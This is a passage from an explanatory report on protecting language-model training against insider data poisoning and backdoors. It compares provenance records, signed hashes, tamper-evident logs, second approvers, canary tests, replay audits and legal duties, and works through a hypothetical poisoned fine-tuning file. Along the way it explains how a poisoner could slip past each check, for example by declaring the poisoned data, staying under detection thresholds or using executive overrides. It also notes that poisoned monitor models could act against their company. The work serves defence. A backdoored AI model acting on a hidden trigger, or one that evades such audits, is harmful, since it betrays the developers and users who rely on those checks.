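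The ranking as a whole deserves some scepticism because it rests on what each group might want and have the resources to do, as there are too few known incidents to count. No case in the table above has been shown to involve a state. Banerjee and Aarne themselves think states are unlikely to sabotage models at current levels of capability, since weapons programmes don't yet depend on those models. Their reason for dismissing criminals also applies to many insiders. Someone who can reach the weights and wants money would do better to sell them than to plant a backdoor. The insiders whose motives are known were stealing secrets, borrowing computing power or pursuing a quarrel over resources.

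The categories also overlap, as Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge. A state that wants to poison post-training data will usually need to recruit an employee or steal an employee's password. Ranking states above insiders therefore gives a developer little help in deciding which to defend against first, because both attacks would involve the same login, dataset and stored weights.

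## Records, divided authority and independent checks

Besides searching finished weights for backdoors, a developer can make data, code and checkpoints hard to change without permission, and keep records of who changed them. A record of where data or weights came from and who has altered them is called their *provenance*. These safeguards target unauthorised changes rather than strange behaviour, so nobody has to guess the trigger. Their main weakness is that an authorised change can also be harmful.

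In a hypothetical case, a company fine-tunes a coding agent on 100,000 examples, stored in 100 files of 1,000 each. One engineer prepares a file with 200 poisoned examples and 800 clean ones. Based on Souly and colleagues' evidence, 200 could be enough for a simple payload. The effect of each safeguard depends mostly on how the engineer gets the file into training.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

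When the company approves the dataset, it can make a list of every file's hash and have the training program check the files against it. If the engineer adds or replaces a file afterwards, the program finds a mismatch and stops. The program will still accept a poisoned file that was there at approval, because its hash is on the list.

An engineer who can edit the list could add a new hash. To prevent this, the approver digitally signs the list, and the program checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the list hasn't changed since someone signed it with the approver's private key. It doesn't show that the files were harmless at the time, or that the approver was the one who signed.

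Hashes can protect finished weights in the same way. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers regularly compare the model serving users with the approved version, which would reveal whether someone had swapped in a poisoned model. They also worry about tampering with the written instructions placed before each conversation, where an attacker could put a backdoor's trigger.

A *tamper-evident log* protects the history of changes. Each entry gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

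hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone deletes the line showing that the engineer uploaded the file, the later hashes no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the hashes, so the company should keep copies that this person can't change, such as on write-once storage. The log doesn't block the poisoned file, but it records which account uploaded it and when, which helps once somebody has a reason to look.

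Developers also change data for legitimate reasons when they filter and reformat them before training. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to log each of these steps. An auditor who has the original files and the filtering program can then rerun the program, and any example that appears only in the company's output must have come from somewhere else. They also want developers to record which model wrote each AI-generated example, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own outputs. Data from outside suppliers are harder to verify. A supplier's signature shows that a file was not changed in transit, but the supplier's own staff may have poisoned it before sending it.

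### A second approver and a separate tester

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to approve changes to datasets and filters, and the release of a model. In the invented case, a colleague would have to approve the engineer's file. If the colleague reads 20 of its 1,000 examples, chosen at random, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is about 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%.

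The colleague will probably reject the file if the poisoned examples contain obviously insecure code, but will probably approve it if they look as ordinary as the data in Phantom Transfer. A busy colleague may also approve the file without reading it, in which case the rule only adds a second name to the log. The rule also fails if the two are working together.

The company can also keep the people who prepare data away from release testing. An engineer who did both jobs could choose tests that avoid the trigger, or keep revising the file until the model passed. Separate testers remove that opportunity, but they are still unlikely to hit a rare trigger with ordinary prompts. They have a better chance if the log leads them to a particular file. They can then fine-tune a second copy of the model without that file and compare the two, though this requires another fine-tuning run.

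An insider might also weaken the filter meant to catch poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest *canary testing*, in which the company plants known malicious samples to see whether the filter removes them. If a filter that used to catch 90 of 100 planted samples now catches 40, it has either broken or been sabotaged. The test covers only the kinds of poison the company thought to plant, and before training starts, staff must remove any planted samples the filter missed.

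All these measures slow people down. Banerjee and Aarne think this cost keeps companies from adopting many of them.

### Checking that the weights came from the declared data

None of these safeguards proves that training used the approved files. An engineer with access to the training machines could leave the approved dataset alone and feed the poisoned file directly into training. An auditor could rule this out by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much computing power as the original.

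In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for tests that need less computation. They found that a model predicts text unusually well just after training on it. The developer hands over the data, the order in which training used them, and the checkpoints. The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that supposedly came just before it. The developer must also derive the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single example then changes the whole order, which makes a false dataset harder to invent afterwards.

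These tests used 1% of the data and 1.3% as much computation as the original training. The researchers tried them on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on other models with up to a billion. The tests are good at exposing a developer who claims to have used data that it skipped. They can't reveal secret extra data, because the auditor doesn't have those data to test. Repeating part of the training run can reveal them, but only if the auditor picks the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or small additions of data.

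*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) checks every training step as it happens. Rachapudi and colleagues criticised this method, but their account of it differs from the original paper's. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint as the trainer, takes the batch of data the trainer declares, and repeats the update for only the last layer or last few layers. The last layer's update doesn't depend on how the earlier layers change in the same step, so an honest trainer's result should match the auditor's almost exactly. The auditor rejects the step if the difference is larger than honest runs produce.

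Checking took about 30% as much computation as training, on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers report reliable detection when at least 10% of a batch was poisoned. If the engineer's 200 examples were scattered at random among batches of 32, most of the affected batches would contain only one, or about 3%, which is well below that level.

PoTS also catches a trainer only if they lie about the batch. If the engineer declares the poisoned file, the auditor trains on the same file, gets the same weights and accepts the step.

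These comparisons need some tolerance because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 comes to 1.00, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) comes to 1.01. Different processors add in different orders and end up with slightly different weights. A malicious change small enough to fall within the tolerance could therefore go undetected.

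In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the tolerance by fixing the order of every sum, the rounding and the random numbers, which makes the computation somewhat slower. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters this way and published its data, code and a checkpoint from every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a training step on an ordinary computer and should get the same result, down to the last bit.

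Replaying the whole run on one such machine isn't feasible, so Gensyn relies on many people each checking some of the steps. If they chose steps at random and made as many checks as there are steps, about 37% of the steps would still be unchecked. Exact replay would expose a secretly added file if somebody checked a step that used it. A poisoned file in the published dataset would pass this check, because the replay would use it too, so people would have to find it by reading the data.

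### What an audit costs

Auditors can save money by checking a random sample of steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes such an audit for a customer who pays an outside firm to fine-tune a model. The firm records a hash for every training step and regularly saves a full checkpoint. The auditor draws the steps to check only after the firm has sealed these records. For each one, the auditor starts from the nearest earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to that step.

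If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks s of them, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. When an auditor checks 10 of 200 steps, the chance is 5% if one step is false, 23% if five are and 41% if ten are. For a 90% chance of picking a single false step, the auditor would have to check 180 of the 200.

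The invented case is easier to audit. Training once on 100,000 examples in batches of 32 takes 3,125 steps, and 200 secret examples scattered at random would affect about 194 of those steps. An auditor who checked 50 steps at random would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one affected step. If the same examples were packed into seven steps, the chance would fall to 11%. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments, attacks that used heavily poisoned batches needed more poisoned examples in total, so packing would probably make the attack less effective.

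The table shows what would happen to the file on three different routes into training.

| Safeguard | In the dataset at approval | Added to storage after approval | Fed directly into training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed list of hashes | Passed | Stopped | Passed |
| Tamper-evident log | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded only if the log covers the training machines |
| Second approver | Stopped if the approver recognises the poison | Passed, because the approver never sees it | Passed, for the same reason |
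| Separate release testers | Probably passed | Probably passed | Probably passed |
| Exact replay of 50 random steps | Passed | Probably caught, if it got into training | Probably caught |

Xia and colleagues tested their system on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained for 100 steps with three planted faults. The auditor drew ten random steps and found a false record at the eighth. Even this partial check took 145 seconds, about 40% of the 363 seconds spent on training, though the run was small.

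The researchers also tried to shorten the audits by concentrating on steps with unusual records. With a smaller model, this cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the fault was an altered learning rate. It raised the time by 38% when the fault was skipped updates, which left little trace in the records. To decide how many steps to check, the researchers used their knowledge of where the faults were, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Recording the 7-billion-parameter model's training so that an auditor could repeat it exactly slowed training by 13% to 50%.

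Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude poison in the declared data. In a simulated control, their audit caught none of it.

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) considers a model whose owner splits the training among several outside firms, some of them dishonest. It reports strong suppression of backdoors when the owner checks only 10% of the steps. Part of the protection comes from assigning work at random, and part from later clean training that weakens any backdoors that got through. Clean training may not be dependable, since it didn't weaken Bouger and colleagues' backdoors at all.

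Replay does not detect poison in the declared data, so someone still has to inspect the data. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured how long this takes on 50,000 labelled images. Checking the labels with a separate, fixed network and then training on the filtered data took 1.08 times as long as training alone. An older method, SPECTRE, took twice as long as training alone because it must first train a model on the suspect data. The faster check produces a list of suspicious examples ranked by score, but it would be harder to apply to a coding agent's examples, which have no simple labels.

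Seddik and Seddik warn that auditors who ignore feature learning may set their budgets too low, because they will overestimate how conspicuous the attacker's trigger must be.

### Research for different levels of security

How much a company records also determines which research would help it. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, sets out three plans for companies with different levels of security.

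| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the trained model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps tamper-proof records of all training data | Yes | No | No |
| Suggested share of additional research effort | 40% | 55% | 5% |

Under Plan A, researchers can study how to filter the recorded data and use it to guide audits. Under Plan B, the engineer's file may leave no record, so researchers have to look for ways to find or disable a backdoor using only the model. Under Plan C, an attacker has little need to poison data, because replacing the deployed model with a disloyal one is probably easier.

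Forethought suspects that frontier companies are currently in Plan C. It gives Plan C the least research effort because better machine-learning techniques can't stop someone from swapping a model. A company's security staff should have nearly the reverse priorities. Comparing the deployed model's hash with the approved model's hash requires no scientific advance, and without that check, even a careful audit may have examined a different model from the one in use.

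Plan B gets the largest share because very capable AI might arrive before companies have built systems to record all their data. Forethought considers Plan A the better long-term answer. It is mainly concerned about future models that can do AI research as well as human experts. It suggests that questioning a present-day model could probably reveal a secret loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger's failed audits make that look too optimistic, at least for narrow loyalties.

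Models used as monitors can also be poisoned. Forethought warns that an insider who knows the trigger could make them act against the company they are supposed to protect.

### Exercises with a poisoner and a defender

Forethought proposes exercises in which a red team poisons a model and a blue team tries to detect or remove the attack. The blue team first commits to its methods. The red team then attacks. Each time it fails, it gets more help, such as more poisoned data, a chance to practise against the blue team's tests, or access to the weights during training. When an attack succeeds, the red team stops changing it while the blue team looks for a better defence. If no defence works, the organisers give the blue team more security measures until it can win reliably.

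These exercises are useful because they test the whole defence against people who are trying to beat it. A company might discover, for example, that its filter stops attackers only if they don't know how it works, which would make the design worth keeping secret. The blind audit at Anthropic showed how much investigators' success can depend on their access.

The exercises can also give misleading results, because a blue team that keeps improving against one fixed attack may learn to catch only that attack. The final test should therefore use a new attack. It should also include some clean models, because a team that knows every model is poisoned has no reason to avoid false alarms.

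Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such exercises. Teams from the intelligence agencies would test the security of companies' systems, and private security firms would try to poison frontier models. These attackers would have more experience than most companies can hire, but the companies would have to give them extensive access, which is itself a security risk.

### Legal duties and company commitments

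Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

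The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits an outside attacker better than an employee using access the company granted. The requirement on poisoned data doesn't specify an attacker, so it may also cover insiders.

A separate part of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for such models. Companies that sign it agree to count insiders among the threats they defend against, to run background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, and to check training data for signs of tampering. But the code's security chapter is mostly about keeping models from being stolen or used without permission, and a company could prevent both while reviewing its training data poorly.

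Companies also set their own rules. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders can learn from such documents what a company intends to do, but a promise to guard against insiders is not evidence that the company would catch the engineer's file. Better evidence would be the share of planted files that reviewers rejected, the number of training steps an outside auditor replayed, or the result of an exercise against a capable red team. A company could publish these results without revealing how its filters work.

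### When an executive overrides the process

An executive who can overrule the security staff could defeat most of these safeguards even if they all work as designed. Suppose the executive orders two employees to approve the poisoned file, and both sign. The hashes will match, and an auditor who replays the training will get the declared result. The log will show two proper approvals, but perhaps not the executive's order.

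Two approvers therefore provide little protection if the same person can dismiss both. Outside audits have a similar weakness. Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor doesn't conspire with the firm being audited, but this is less certain if the executive chooses and pays the auditor.

A company could give one of the required signing keys to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an auditor who answers to the board. It could also keep a copy of the log outside the company. Staff sometimes have to replace a faulty model quickly, so banning overrides would be unwise, but the system could automatically report each override to the outside keyholder so that an executive would have to explain it.

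Customers can partly protect themselves even if a developer's leaders are dishonest. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy models from several developers and use them to check each other's work. An executive at one company can't easily tamper with another's model, though both models' training data could still include the same poisoned web pages.
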